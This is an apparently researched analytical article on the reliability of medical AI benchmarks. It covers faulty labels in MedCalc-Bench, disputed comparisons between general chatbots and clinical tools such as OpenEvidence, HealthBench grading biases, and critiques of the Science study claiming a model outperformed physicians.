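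Finally, three physicians who co-wrote the paper worked through 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements, one physician per case and mostly without seeing either label. The original labels matched the physicians' answers in 10 cases, and the new labels matched in 37.

The mistakes had several causes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have used a haemoglobin value as the value for albumin, a different blood protein. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice. GPT-3.5 matched a patient with low blood sugar to a correction meant for high blood sugar. Other cases had no single right answer. Some notes covered weeks of illness, and the question didn't say which day it was about. In another case, the right methadone dose conversion depended on which year's guideline the doctor used.

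Both rates of about 27% came from Gemini, so they don't independently confirm each other, and it may not have flagged the same cases each time. The 50 cases the physicians reviewed were chosen for disagreement, so their result doesn't mean that 80% of all the original labels are wrong. Ye and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the original labels are wrong if every unflagged label is right, and at most 9% of the new ones. That still depends on extrapolating from 50 cases to 286. The exact rate is uncertain, but it is well supported that the original key contains many errors and that the new one is better. The new key still contains errors, since it disagreed with the physicians in 13 of the 50 cases.

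Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. On 887 test cases marked with the new labels, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. This gap reflects the difference in training, because both copies were marked on the same test with the same key. Ye and colleagues suggest reading it as the uncertainty that the choice of labels adds to an evaluation, but their experiment never changed the labels used for marking, so it doesn't show how much an existing model's score would rise if someone corrected the key.

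The comparison also favoured the second copy, because Gemini had produced both that copy's training labels and the test labels. The second copy may therefore have learned Gemini's conventions as well as better medicine. The experiment still shows that a model trained on faulty labels learns different answers, which matters because developers use benchmarks for training as well as testing.

### How wrong labels change a score and a ranking

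If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, a model's expected score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

where $a$ is how often the model is right when the label is right, and $m$ is how often it gives the same wrong answer as a faulty label. With 20% faulty labels, a perfect model ($a = 1$, $m = 0$) scores only 80%.

A cap like this can be harmful because it may not lower every score equally. For example, two models might be tested on 1,000 cases, 200 of which have faulty labels. Model A is good at the calculations. Model B tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-4, perhaps because it learned from the benchmark's training cases.

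| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cases with a right label: correct answers | 720 | 720 |
| 200 cases with a wrong label: correct answers | 180 | 100 |
| 200 cases with a wrong label: same mistake as the label | 0 | 100 |
| **True accuracy** | **90%** | **82%** |
| **Benchmark score** | **72%** | **82%** |

In this invented example, the better model loses by ten points. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's data, removing suspect questions hardly changed the ranking, but that study covered exam questions written for people. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater when a language model wrote the labels, because related models are likely to share its mistakes.

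MedCalc-Bench's developers have since released two updated versions. Anthropic reported a MedCalc-Bench result when it launched Claude for Healthcare, and Ye and colleagues present evidence that Anthropic probably used the original labels. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so a MedCalc-Bench result without a version number is weak evidence of how well a model calculates.

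## General chatbots compared with specialist clinical tools

Doctors with a question at work can ask a general chatbot or a specialist tool such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Both specialist tools search medical texts before they answer, and their makers present them as more reliable than general chatbots. In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that three general models had scored higher than both tools. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026, and OpenEvidence called for its retraction.

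### Three tests

The team, mostly based at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, drew 500 random questions from MedQA and 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. They typed all of them into the two clinical tools' websites by hand because they had no programming access to either.

The published paper added a third test of 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT while caring for patients. Six systems answered each question. The sixth was Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer, giving 1,800 ratings in total.

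| System | MedQA, preprint (95% interval) | HealthBench, preprint (95% interval) | HealthBench, published | Real queries, published (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, later GPT-5.2 | 96.2% (94.1–97.6) | 97.0% (96.0–98.0) | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, later 3.1 Pro | 94.6% (92.3–96.3) | 90.5% (88.7–92.3) | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, later Opus 4.6 | 91.4% (88.6–93.6) | 87.7% (85.5–89.9) | 77.0% | 3.52 |
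| OpenEvidence | 89.6% (86.6–92.0) | 74.3% (71.4–77.2) | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% (85.3–90.9) | 75.2% (72.3–78.1) | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | – | 3.27 |

The newer Gemini scored highest on MedQA in the published comparison, at 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. With 500 questions, the 95% interval is about 95.6–98.5%. The clinical tools' MedQA scores were the same as in the preprint because the team had collected those answers between September and November 2025 and did not collect new ones, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The published version therefore compared the tools with general models up to five months newer. The preprint's comparison was fairer in this respect, and it found no significant difference between OpenEvidence and Claude on MedQA (p = 0.52).

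The tools' HealthBench answers also dated from the autumn, yet their scores fell by 12 to 14 points between the two versions. If the same answers were marked both times, the whole drop came from differences in the marking.

### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each HealthBench conversation, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a version of the test in a UK government software collection, gives the example of a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. The last column below shows the result if the grader finds the same answer too technical.

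| Criterion | Points | Answer judged clear | Answer judged too technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommends asking a clinician about the dose | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 | 0 | −2 |
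| **Score** | **out of 22** | **22 (100%)** | **20 (91%)** |

The second answer loses nine percentage points for its style, although its medical content is no worse. Kucharski quotes a more extreme example from a LinkedIn post by OpenEvidence, which said that one of its answers had scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header.

One example doesn't support the company's claim that HealthBench mostly measures style. Communication quality accounts for only 8% of the criteria and instruction-following for another 4%, compared with 33% for accuracy. Unless the communication and instruction-following criteria are weighted unusually heavily, they can't explain a gap of 14 to 25 points between OpenEvidence and the general models.

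Completeness is the largest category, with 39% of the criteria. A tool that gives doctors short answers will lose points there even when a busy doctor would have preferred them. In the preprint, the clinical tools as a group scored significantly lower than the general models on completeness, communication and awareness of context, but the authors reported no such group difference for accuracy. That comparison had little statistical power because it included only two tools and three general models, and GPT-5 alone did beat both tools on accuracy.

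### Automated graders and their makers' models

An automated grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion as met or not met. In the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did all the grading. OpenAI also created the test, and another of its models scored highest.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1, as a grader, agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Later checks of other graders mostly support this, using macro F1, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for coin-tossing. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against physicians on 29,511 judgements, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) used a much smaller sample of 52 cases and found that graders scored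 0.667–0.674, slightly below the physicians' 0.728.

Matching the doctors is a weak test of a grader because the doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Graders also disagree with one another. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three graders from different model families compared pairs of HealthBench answers, and all three gave the same verdict (win, tie or loss) on only 37.7% of the pairs. Random disagreements tend to cancel out over 500 prompts, but a consistent preference for one system's answers would still skew the result.

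Some models favour their own answers when grading. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this bias could significantly skew HealthBench scores, and that criteria with negative points made it worse. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which compared medical answers without a rubric, found a marked self-preference in GPT-5.5. Its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with those of physicians (−0.20).

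For the published version, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This limits the influence of any one company, since each model has only one of the three votes on its own answers. But all three graders were also being evaluated, and neither clinical tool was a grader. If all three are biased towards the way general chatbots write, voting won't remove that bias. Feng and colleagues also tried a panel of three models, and its rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07), although that figure is rough because there were only four systems to rank.

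Switching from GPT-4.1 to a panel of graders didn't reduce the gap. OpenEvidence trailed the weakest general model by 13.4 points in the preprint and 14.4 in the published version, so a GPT-4.1 preference for OpenAI's models can't explain why the clinical tools came last. The scores are much less stable than the gap. GPT-5's 97.0% in the preprint is close to the 95.7% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 thinking model on a subset of criteria validated by at least two physicians, but far above the 67.2% OpenAI reported on the full test. A HealthBench percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criteria and grader were used.

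### What the reviewers changed

The original manuscript used only two tests, MedQA and HealthBench. One of the two reviewers objected that the HealthBench test, its grader and a model being tested all came from OpenAI, which the reviewer called "unavoidable epistemic circularity". This reviewer also said that the lack of a blinded physician evaluation severely weakened confidence in the results, and that the general models could have seen both public tests during training. The other reviewer thought it very likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench to develop its later models. The editor told the authors to address contamination and add a blinded evaluation by clinicians, and they responded with the 100 real queries.

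The first reviewer also listed missing details, including the prompts, the sampling procedure, the temperature and how the team had used the tools' websites. The authors supplied most of these. They had set the general models' temperature to zero and left web search on, so those models might have been able to look up some MedQA questions online. They couldn't disclose the clinical tools' hidden instructions because the companies keep them private. They declined to match the length or format of the answers, arguing that presentation is part of what doctors get from each product. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it makes it harder to tell whether a low score reflects a product's medical content or its presentation.

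In the second round of review, the reviewer wrote that the physicians' ratings "should be the primary evidence" and that HealthBench should be supplementary. The authors agreed and said so in the paper.

The conclusions also became more modest in the published version. In the preprint, the authors suggested that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models "may become increasingly artificial". They later removed this remark, along with their comparisons of the two groups, one of which was not significant (94.1% against 89.0% on MedQA, p = 0.056), and the companies' own figures for how many doctors use the tools. They had also argued that a model's scale and general training may matter more than medical specialisation for "medical competency". In the published version they limit this claim to "particular tasks", but still say it has implications for procurement and regulation.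 Two products with undisclosed designs are weak evidence for any claim about specialisation, since either could have done badly because of a poor search engine or an older underlying model.

### OpenEvidence's objections and its own exam scores

In a LinkedIn post, OpenEvidence complained that other models had seen the benchmark questions and answers, that HealthBench rewarded arbitrary style, and that the authors added the real queries only after reviewers had objected. The last point is true but hardly a flaw, since the reviewers had asked for better evidence and the authors collected it. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports a stronger objection from the company, that the authors had not been open about how they selected those queries. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the team published its scoring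 rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody outside NYU can repeat this test directly. The makers of UpToDate made a similar complaint.

OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to help build a competing in-house product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Kucharski notes that some of the company's claims concern private events, which he could not check. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by its study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The interests listed in the preprint included consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini. Blinding makes it harder for such interests to affect the ratings, but they could still affect the choice of questions.

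The company has a large commercial interest of its own. Palmer reports that investors value it at $12 billion and that it earns money from advertisements shown to doctors. In summer 2025 it announced that its AI was the first to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam. Vishwanath and colleagues measured 89.6% on similar questions and pointed out that this fell short of the company's claim.

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the study compared models that had the test answers in their training data with one that had deliberately not been trained on them. Yet in September 2026, three months after calling MedQA contaminated, the company promoted its new Darwin model's perfect score on the benchmark (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Some of MedQA's answer keys are wrong, so a perfect score is a reason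 to suspect contamination unless OpenEvidence had corrected or removed those questions.

The company's inconsistency doesn't make its objection wrong. MedQA is weak evidence for ranking these products whether OpenEvidence comes first or last.

### A rival test with the opposite ranking

Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. Feng and colleagues posted the results less than two weeks later. Physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The general models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published NYU study had also included Gemini 3.1 Pro.

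This time OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.4–30.8). The margin was almost as large among physicians without an OpenEvidence account (22.6 points), so familiarity with the product doesn't explain it.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 it emailed, only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The authors were not affiliated with the company, planned the analysis in advance and released the questions, answers and ratings. Outsiders can therefore reanalyse this study much more easily than NYU's, but they would still be relying on data the company helped collect.

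Each test took its questions from users of one of the two kinds of product. Doctors may learn which questions suit a tool and ask it more of those, which would favour GPT in the NYU test and OpenEvidence in the other. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence questions far longer. But length may not be the main difference, because none of the 20 random examples in Feng and colleagues' appendix is longer than a sentence.

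The choice of questions can't fully explain the difference in results either. Feng and colleagues also gave physicians 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence again came first, with a lead of 14.1% on accuracy (3.3–25.3). The NYU team's automated graders had placed it well behind on the same benchmark. Newer product versions may account for some of this reversal, but the change from automated graders using a rubric to physicians choosing between two answers is at least as plausible a cause. HealthBench results therefore can't show which kind of product is better.

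### The ranking without MedQA and HealthBench

The NYU study's best evidence comes from its 100 real queries. Clinicians' ratings of single answers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.10–0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But most disagreements were by a single point, and all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall.

A rough calculation shows how much 100 queries can establish. If one system's lead over another varied from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.7 points (an assumed figure), the 95% margin of error on its average lead would be

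$$1.96 \times \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.14$$

OpenEvidence scored 0.28 to 0.38 points lower than the three general models, a gap that is probably real for questions like these. The differences among the general models, and between OpenEvidence and Google's free search summary, are too small to rank them. In the paper's own tests, only the differences between the general models and the lower-scoring group were significant.

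UpToDate's position is much less certain, because it refused to answer 19 of the 100 queries. OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1–3%. The authors' replies to the reviewers don't give the score for a refusal, but they mention excluding refusals when they analysed low-scoring answers, which suggests that refusals scored badly. If each counted as 1 out of 4, UpToDate's average on the questions it did answer would be

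$$\frac{100 \times 3.17 - 19 \times 1}{81} \approx 3.68$$

Leaving out refusals could raise UpToDate's average from 3.17 to above Gemini's 3.62, if each refusal had received the lowest score. If each had scored 2, the average would rise to 3.44, and if the team had already left refusals out, it would stay at 3.17. The 81 questions UpToDate answered may also have been easier. Refusals matter far less for OpenEvidence, whose average would rise to 3.31 at most. A doctor who gets no answer has wasted some time but hasn't received bad advice, so a refusal shouldn't automatically count as the worst possible answer. UpToDate's low rank may show only that it answers fewer questions.

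Presentation accounts for part of OpenEvidence's lower overall score. It scored 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, it averaged 3.37 on the other three, and scoring 3.37 for clarity too would have closed about half of its gap with Claude. Formatting can also influence clinicians who are meant to be judging content. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* found that bold text and lists affected which model's answers clinicians preferred.

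The clinicians' written comments only partly support the authors' conclusion that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge". OpenEvidence received 4 comments about factual errors, close to the 3 each for GPT and Claude, but 12 about missing safety-critical information, compared with 4 each for GPT and Claude. The comments were optional and the authors sorted them into categories afterwards, so these counts are suggestive at best.

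The NYU test didn't show that general models are safer, because harmful content and invented information did not differ significantly between the systems (p = 0.55 and p = 0.42). Its 100 queries were also too few to compare rare dangers. Specialist tools did better in NOHARM, a larger safety test that Palmer describes. Four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate, made severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for general models. Most of these errors were omissions. OpenEvidence also missed fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health on the Mount Sinai triage prompts.

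Without the two public benchmarks, the results still show that general models outperformed OpenEvidence on one hospital's questions in February 2026. It is doubtful that they outperformed UpToDate, and the results do not establish that general models outperform specialist tools more broadly.

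## The claim in Science that a model outperformed physicians

On 30 April 2026, *Science* published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, in which Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and other institutions compared language models with doctors. Some news outlets reported in headlines that AI had beaten emergency room doctors, and commentators repeated a score of 89% for the model against 34% for physicians. These two claims come from different experiments, with different models, doctors and scoring.

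### Six experiments

The team had already posted a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). They tested OpenAI's o1-preview in five experiments with written cases, and its successor, o1, on real emergency patients. Both models date from late 2024 and work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Cases | Compared with | What earned a good score | Preprint result |
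|---|---|---|---|
| 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | GPT-4, on 70 of the cases | Correct diagnosis in the list | 78.3% (95% interval 70.7–84.8) |
| 20 teaching cases in four stages | GPT-4 and doctors from an earlier study | Well-documented reasoning | Perfect score in 78 of 80 answers, against 28 of 80 for senior doctors |
| Five management cases, "Grey Matters" | GPT-4 and doctors from an earlier trial | Points on a checklist | Median 86%, against 34% for doctors without AI |
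| Six diagnostic cases, "Landmark" | GPT-4 and doctors from another trial | Points on a checklist | Median 97%, against 74% for doctors without AI |
| Five questions about the probability of disease | GPT-4 and 553 practitioners | Closeness to published probabilities | Smaller average error than practitioners on 11 of 12 estimates |
| 79 emergency patients | GPT-4o and two doctors recruited for the test | Correct or very close diagnosis in a list of five | At triage, 65.8% against 54.4% and 48.1% |

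The published version has slightly different figures, including 89% instead of 86% on the management cases and 76 emergency patients instead of 79. The published figures appear in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the newsletter writer allenlimd that is also online at *Science* as an eLetter (a reader's comment on the paper).

In the preprint, the team claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but its own results contradict this, and the title of the *Science* paper no longer includes the word "superhuman". On the Landmark cases, the model's lead over doctors without AI had an interval from −0.4 to 40.9 points, so it was not statistically significant. The model also didn't list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In one question about a urinary tract infection, the true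 probability after a positive test was at most 8.3%, but the practitioners' median answer was 80% and the model's was 90%.

### Where the 34% comes from

The 34% comes from a randomised trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran between November 2023 and April 2024 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024). The 92 physicians, about a quarter of them still in training, had an hour to answer as many of five cases as they could. The median score was 41% for the half who could use GPT-4 and 34% for the others, who could use anything except a language model.

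Goh and colleagues deliberately chose cases without a clear right answer, and expert panels gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. The researchers warned that a score of 40% was only a share of the points available, not a pass or a fail. The doctors' score therefore doesn't mean that they got two thirds of their decisions wrong.

The supplement to the trial's published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, includes an example of a response with a score like this. In the case, a 72-year-old woman has short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder surgery. One physician, who scored 8 out of 23 (35%), ordered a heart ultrasound, held off on full-dose blood thinners because of the recent surgery, and planned to send her home with a suitable heart monitor and an early cardiology appointment.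 When asked which blood thinner would be best if she needed one, the physician named two that earned full marks.

The physician lost two points on the rubric for deciding to wait and the other 13 for omissions. Some omissions matter, such as a low dose of blood thinner to prevent clots after surgery. A busy doctor might consider others, such as the cost of the monitor, without typing them out.

### How a checklist can reward long answers

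allenlimd's main argument is that such rubrics favour whoever lists the most. In a management case about unexplained weight loss, one question offers 19 points across 22 items. An abdominal CT scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food, and unnecessary tests lose no points.

A small invented rubric shows the effect. A 60-year-old man is tired and has iron-deficiency anaemia. A doctor gives a focused answer, and a model lists everything it can.

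| Item | Focused answer | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the stomach and bowel with a camera | 1 | 1 |
| Blood test for coeliac disease | 1 | 1 |
| Ask about painkillers that cause bleeding | 1 | 1 |
| Start iron tablets | 1 | 1 |
| Urine test for blood | 0 | 1 |
| Kidney function test | 0 | 1 |
| Vitamin B12 and folate levels | 0 | 1 |
| Ask about diet | 0 | 1 |
| **Score without penalties** | **4 of 8 (50%)** | **8 of 8 (100%)** |
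| Bone marrow biopsy, not needed | – | −2 |
| Liver biopsy, not needed | – | −2 |
| Whole-body PET scan, not needed | – | −2 |
| **Score with penalties** | **4** | **2** |

The focused answer now wins, but only because of the size of the penalty. If each unnecessary test costs $\lambda$ points, the exhaustive answer loses when

$$8 - 3\lambda < 4, \qquad \text{that is, when } \lambda > \tfrac{4}{3}$$

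With a penalty of one point per test, the exhaustive answer would still score higher, 5 to 4. Someone has to decide how bad an unneeded biopsy is compared with a forgotten urine test, and a rubric without penalties in effect treats the unneeded biopsy as harmless.

The rubric for the woman with atrial fibrillation is less lopsided than the one for weight loss because it caps several lists, so that only two of three extra checks can earn points. It still never deducts points. The best physician answer in the supplement scored 21 out of 23 and included two heart blood tests that did not affect the score.

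In a real example from the diagnostic puzzles, Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which tests to order for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The model proposed more than 30, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below full marks. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Brodeur, the study's first author, said the model tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good. The graders' mark therefore didn't reflect a fault that Brodeur himself recognises.

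### How much of the gap length could explain

Goh and colleagues had written in their preprint that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better "merely through verbosity alone". The journal version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, reports that each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points out of 100. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

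The same figure gives a rough idea of what length could do for o1-preview. The preprint estimates its lead over doctors without AI at 49.0 points (31.7–66.3). If length were the only cause, the model's answers would have to be longer by

$$\frac{49.0}{0.3} \times 100 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ characters}$$

or very roughly 2,500 words per case. That seems too much, so the model probably also made more good suggestions than the doctors did. But the 0.3 comes from doctors' answers, and a model that fills its extra space with checklist items may gain points faster than a doctor who writes longer sentences.

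Other differences between the two sides are harder to put a number on. The doctors without AI had a median of about ten minutes per case. Different graders marked the two sides, and those who marked o1-preview had only its five answers in front of them, one per case. A slightly more generous pair of graders would have raised the model's score without any change in its advice. (The newsletter's summary of the critique is wrong to say that the physicians answered different cases. On the management test, the five cases were the same.)

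The trial's researchers, several of whom also worked on the *Science* paper, defend the rubric in the journal version. They note that established exams of doctors' clinical skills also give no negative marks, that the caps limit the reward for exhaustive answers, and that separate ratings of potential harm differed little between physicians with and without GPT-4. This is a reasonable defence of the trial, which compared doctors with doctors, but a weaker one of o1-preview's 89% score, because the preprint has no harm ratings for that model's answers. A search found no reply from Brodeur and colleagues to the eLetter.

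New graders could settle much of the dispute with little effort by marking the five answers from o1-preview mixed in with a sample of the old physician answers, and counting the unnecessary and harmful suggestions in each. Until someone does this, the 89% shows that the model covers far more of an expert checklist than a hurried doctor does, but the checklist doesn't measure whether the model's patients would be better managed.

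### Whether the other experiments show the same bias

According to allenlimd, the model's advantage was largest where the scoring rewarded lists. It was small or absent wherever the scoring measured focused judgment, as it did for the dangerous diagnoses, the Landmark cases and the probability questions.

The pattern is less clear than that. The score for dangerous diagnoses counts how many of them appear in the answer, so a long list should help there too, yet o1-preview had no significant advantage. Its lead of about 20 points on the Landmark cases was not small, but it missed statistical significance because the model answered each of the six cases only once. In the original trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 led the doctors by only 16 points, but that lead was significant (confidence interval 2–30), with three runs instead of one. On the probability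 questions, o1-preview was usually closer to the truth than the practitioners.

The critique is stronger on the diagnostic puzzles. Graders used the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5 and gives full marks if the exact diagnosis is anywhere in the list. For one patient with a rare skin infection, o1-preview listed anthrax first but still scored 5 because the correct diagnosis was third. On 101 of the cases, the model listed the correct diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and among its first ten 81.2% of the time. Doctors need a list of possibilities early on, so giving credit for a third-place answer is defensible, but 81.2% shouldn't be read as the share of patients the model diagnosed correctly.

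### The emergency department experiment

The test on emergency patients avoids many of these problems. Brodeur and colleagues randomly sampled patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel and took the text of their records at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two internal medicine physicians and two models, o1 and GPT-4o, read the same text and named possible diagnoses. The researchers cut every list to five diagnoses, which limits the advantage of naming many. The records were private, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

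Two other physicians, both co-authors, worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the full record and then graded the lists. A program had put all the lists into the same format, and the graders answered "can't tell" for about 84% of them when asked whether a human or a model had written them. A Bond score of 4 or 5, meaning an exact or very close diagnosis, counted as a success. (The eLetter describes these as cases where o1 put the diagnosis at the top of its list, but a place anywhere among the five was enough.)

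The published percentages convert into these counts:

| Exact or very close diagnosis, of 76 patients | On arrival | On admission |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| Physician 1 | 42 (55.3%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Physician 2 | 38 (50.0%) | 53 (69.7%) |

On arrival, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. Under an exact test, that lead is statistically significant only if the physician was right about at most four of the patients o1 got wrong. By admission, the lead had shrunk to two patients, which could easily be due to chance. allenlimd calls o1 and the physicians equivalent at that point, but 76 patients are too few to show equivalence, and o1 was still right about nine more patients than the other physician.

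The small number of doctors is a bigger limitation than the number of patients. On admission, the two physicians differed by seven patients, which is more than the gap between o1 and the better physician. Against another two doctors, o1 might have won by more or lost.

The physicians were also internists rather than emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine and writes the newsletter youcanknowthings, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that emergency doctors have far more practice at working with so little information. She notes that the internists caught up at admission, the stage they normally handle. Their experience may be the reason, but another possible reason is that the records by then included the treating doctors' own assessment and plan, so everyone had access to what the hospital team already thought was wrong. Internists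 are a defensible choice for a pure test of diagnosis, since every patient in the sample ended up on a general medical ward or in intensive care, but a comparison with them can't support a claim about emergency doctors.

### Why this was not a test of triage

Nobody in this experiment had to decide how urgently a patient needed care. The information from the patient's arrival included the triage nurse's acuity number, a rating of urgency. The hospital had admitted all the patients, so the sample included nobody with a minor complaint who could safely have gone home. The experiment therefore could not have measured over-triage even if the team had asked for a level of urgency.

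Good triage can also lower a doctor's score for diagnosis. Panthagani explains that an emergency doctor who can list five diagnoses will include some that could kill the patient, even if they are unlikely. For a patient with chest pain, the doctor will list a heart attack before heartburn. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the doctor may score badly despite having done the right thing. Instead of scoring diagnoses this way, she suggests measuring how often a model misses deadly conditions. The study's closest measure was the share of dangerous diagnoses listed in the teaching cases. o1-preview listed a median of 92%, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors.

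The authors don't claim much more than this for the emergency test. In the preprint, they call it a proof of concept and write that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next, "and not diagnostic accuracy".

### Related tests by other teams

A direct replication would be difficult because outsiders can't easily get the hospital's records and the Landmark cases have never been public. Keeping the cases private keeps them out of training data, but it also means other researchers can't use them.

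A related study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, found that models did poorly at early diagnosis when cases were revealed step by step. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data, but each failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. By contrast, o1's lead over the physicians was largest when the least information was available. The two results may be compatible, because a list can contain the correct diagnosis and still omit others that a careful doctor would want to rule out. The models' high failure rate also doesn't show that doctors would do better on the same cases.

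*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a plan for a further study, describes the same weakness in a test of 21 models, which may be the same study. It also describes a randomised cardiology trial of AMIE, a medical model. In 46.7% of cases, three blinded specialists preferred the assessments that cardiologists wrote with AMIE's help, and in 32.7% they preferred those by cardiologists alone. This supports the idea that models can help with difficult cases, but the trial tested a different model, working alongside doctors.

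### What the headlines added

The emergency experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that o1, given the text of a patient's record, listed the correct diagnosis more often than two internal medicine physicians when the patient arrived, and at least about as often at admission. The improvement over older models also looks real. On 70 of the diagnostic puzzles, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 (p = 0.015).

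The first sentence of the press release went further, saying that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called this too optimistic because the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage patients. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* said that o1-preview had "proved that it could conduct real world triage in emergency rooms". That is wrong about both the task and the model, since the study gave the emergency patients' records to o1, not o1-preview.

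NPR's first headline said that AI had outperformed emergency room doctors. NPR corrected the headline the next day, according to a note below the story on an Alaskan station's website (KMXT's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)). Fortune's headline combined the emergency room claim with the quotation "We're already at the ceiling", but Brodeur had said that about multiple-choice tests. The researchers were more careful in interviews. Arjun Manrai, a senior author, told NPR that the findings don't support replacing doctors.

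Headlines like these deserve as much checking as the alarming ones about ChatGPT Health. The 52% figure came from four vignettes, and the 89% came from five cases with one answer each. OpenAI had a commercial reason to re-run the Mount Sinai test and look for flaws, but no company has a similar reason to question a result in which its own model beats doctors. Errors in a favourable study may therefore go unnoticed for longer, and they can harm patients too. If a hospital let a model choose tests because it had scored 89% on a checklist with no penalty for unnecessary tests, some patients could have biopsies they didn't need.

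## A randomised test with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how 1,298 UK adults made medical decisions with a chatbot or with their usual sources, and reported the results in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). People who used a chatbot were worse at naming a likely condition than people who used their usual sources, and no better at choosing where to seek care. None of the disputed tests of triage, exam knowledge or diagnosis recorded what ordinary people decided to do after using a chatbot.

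### Ten scenarios and four groups

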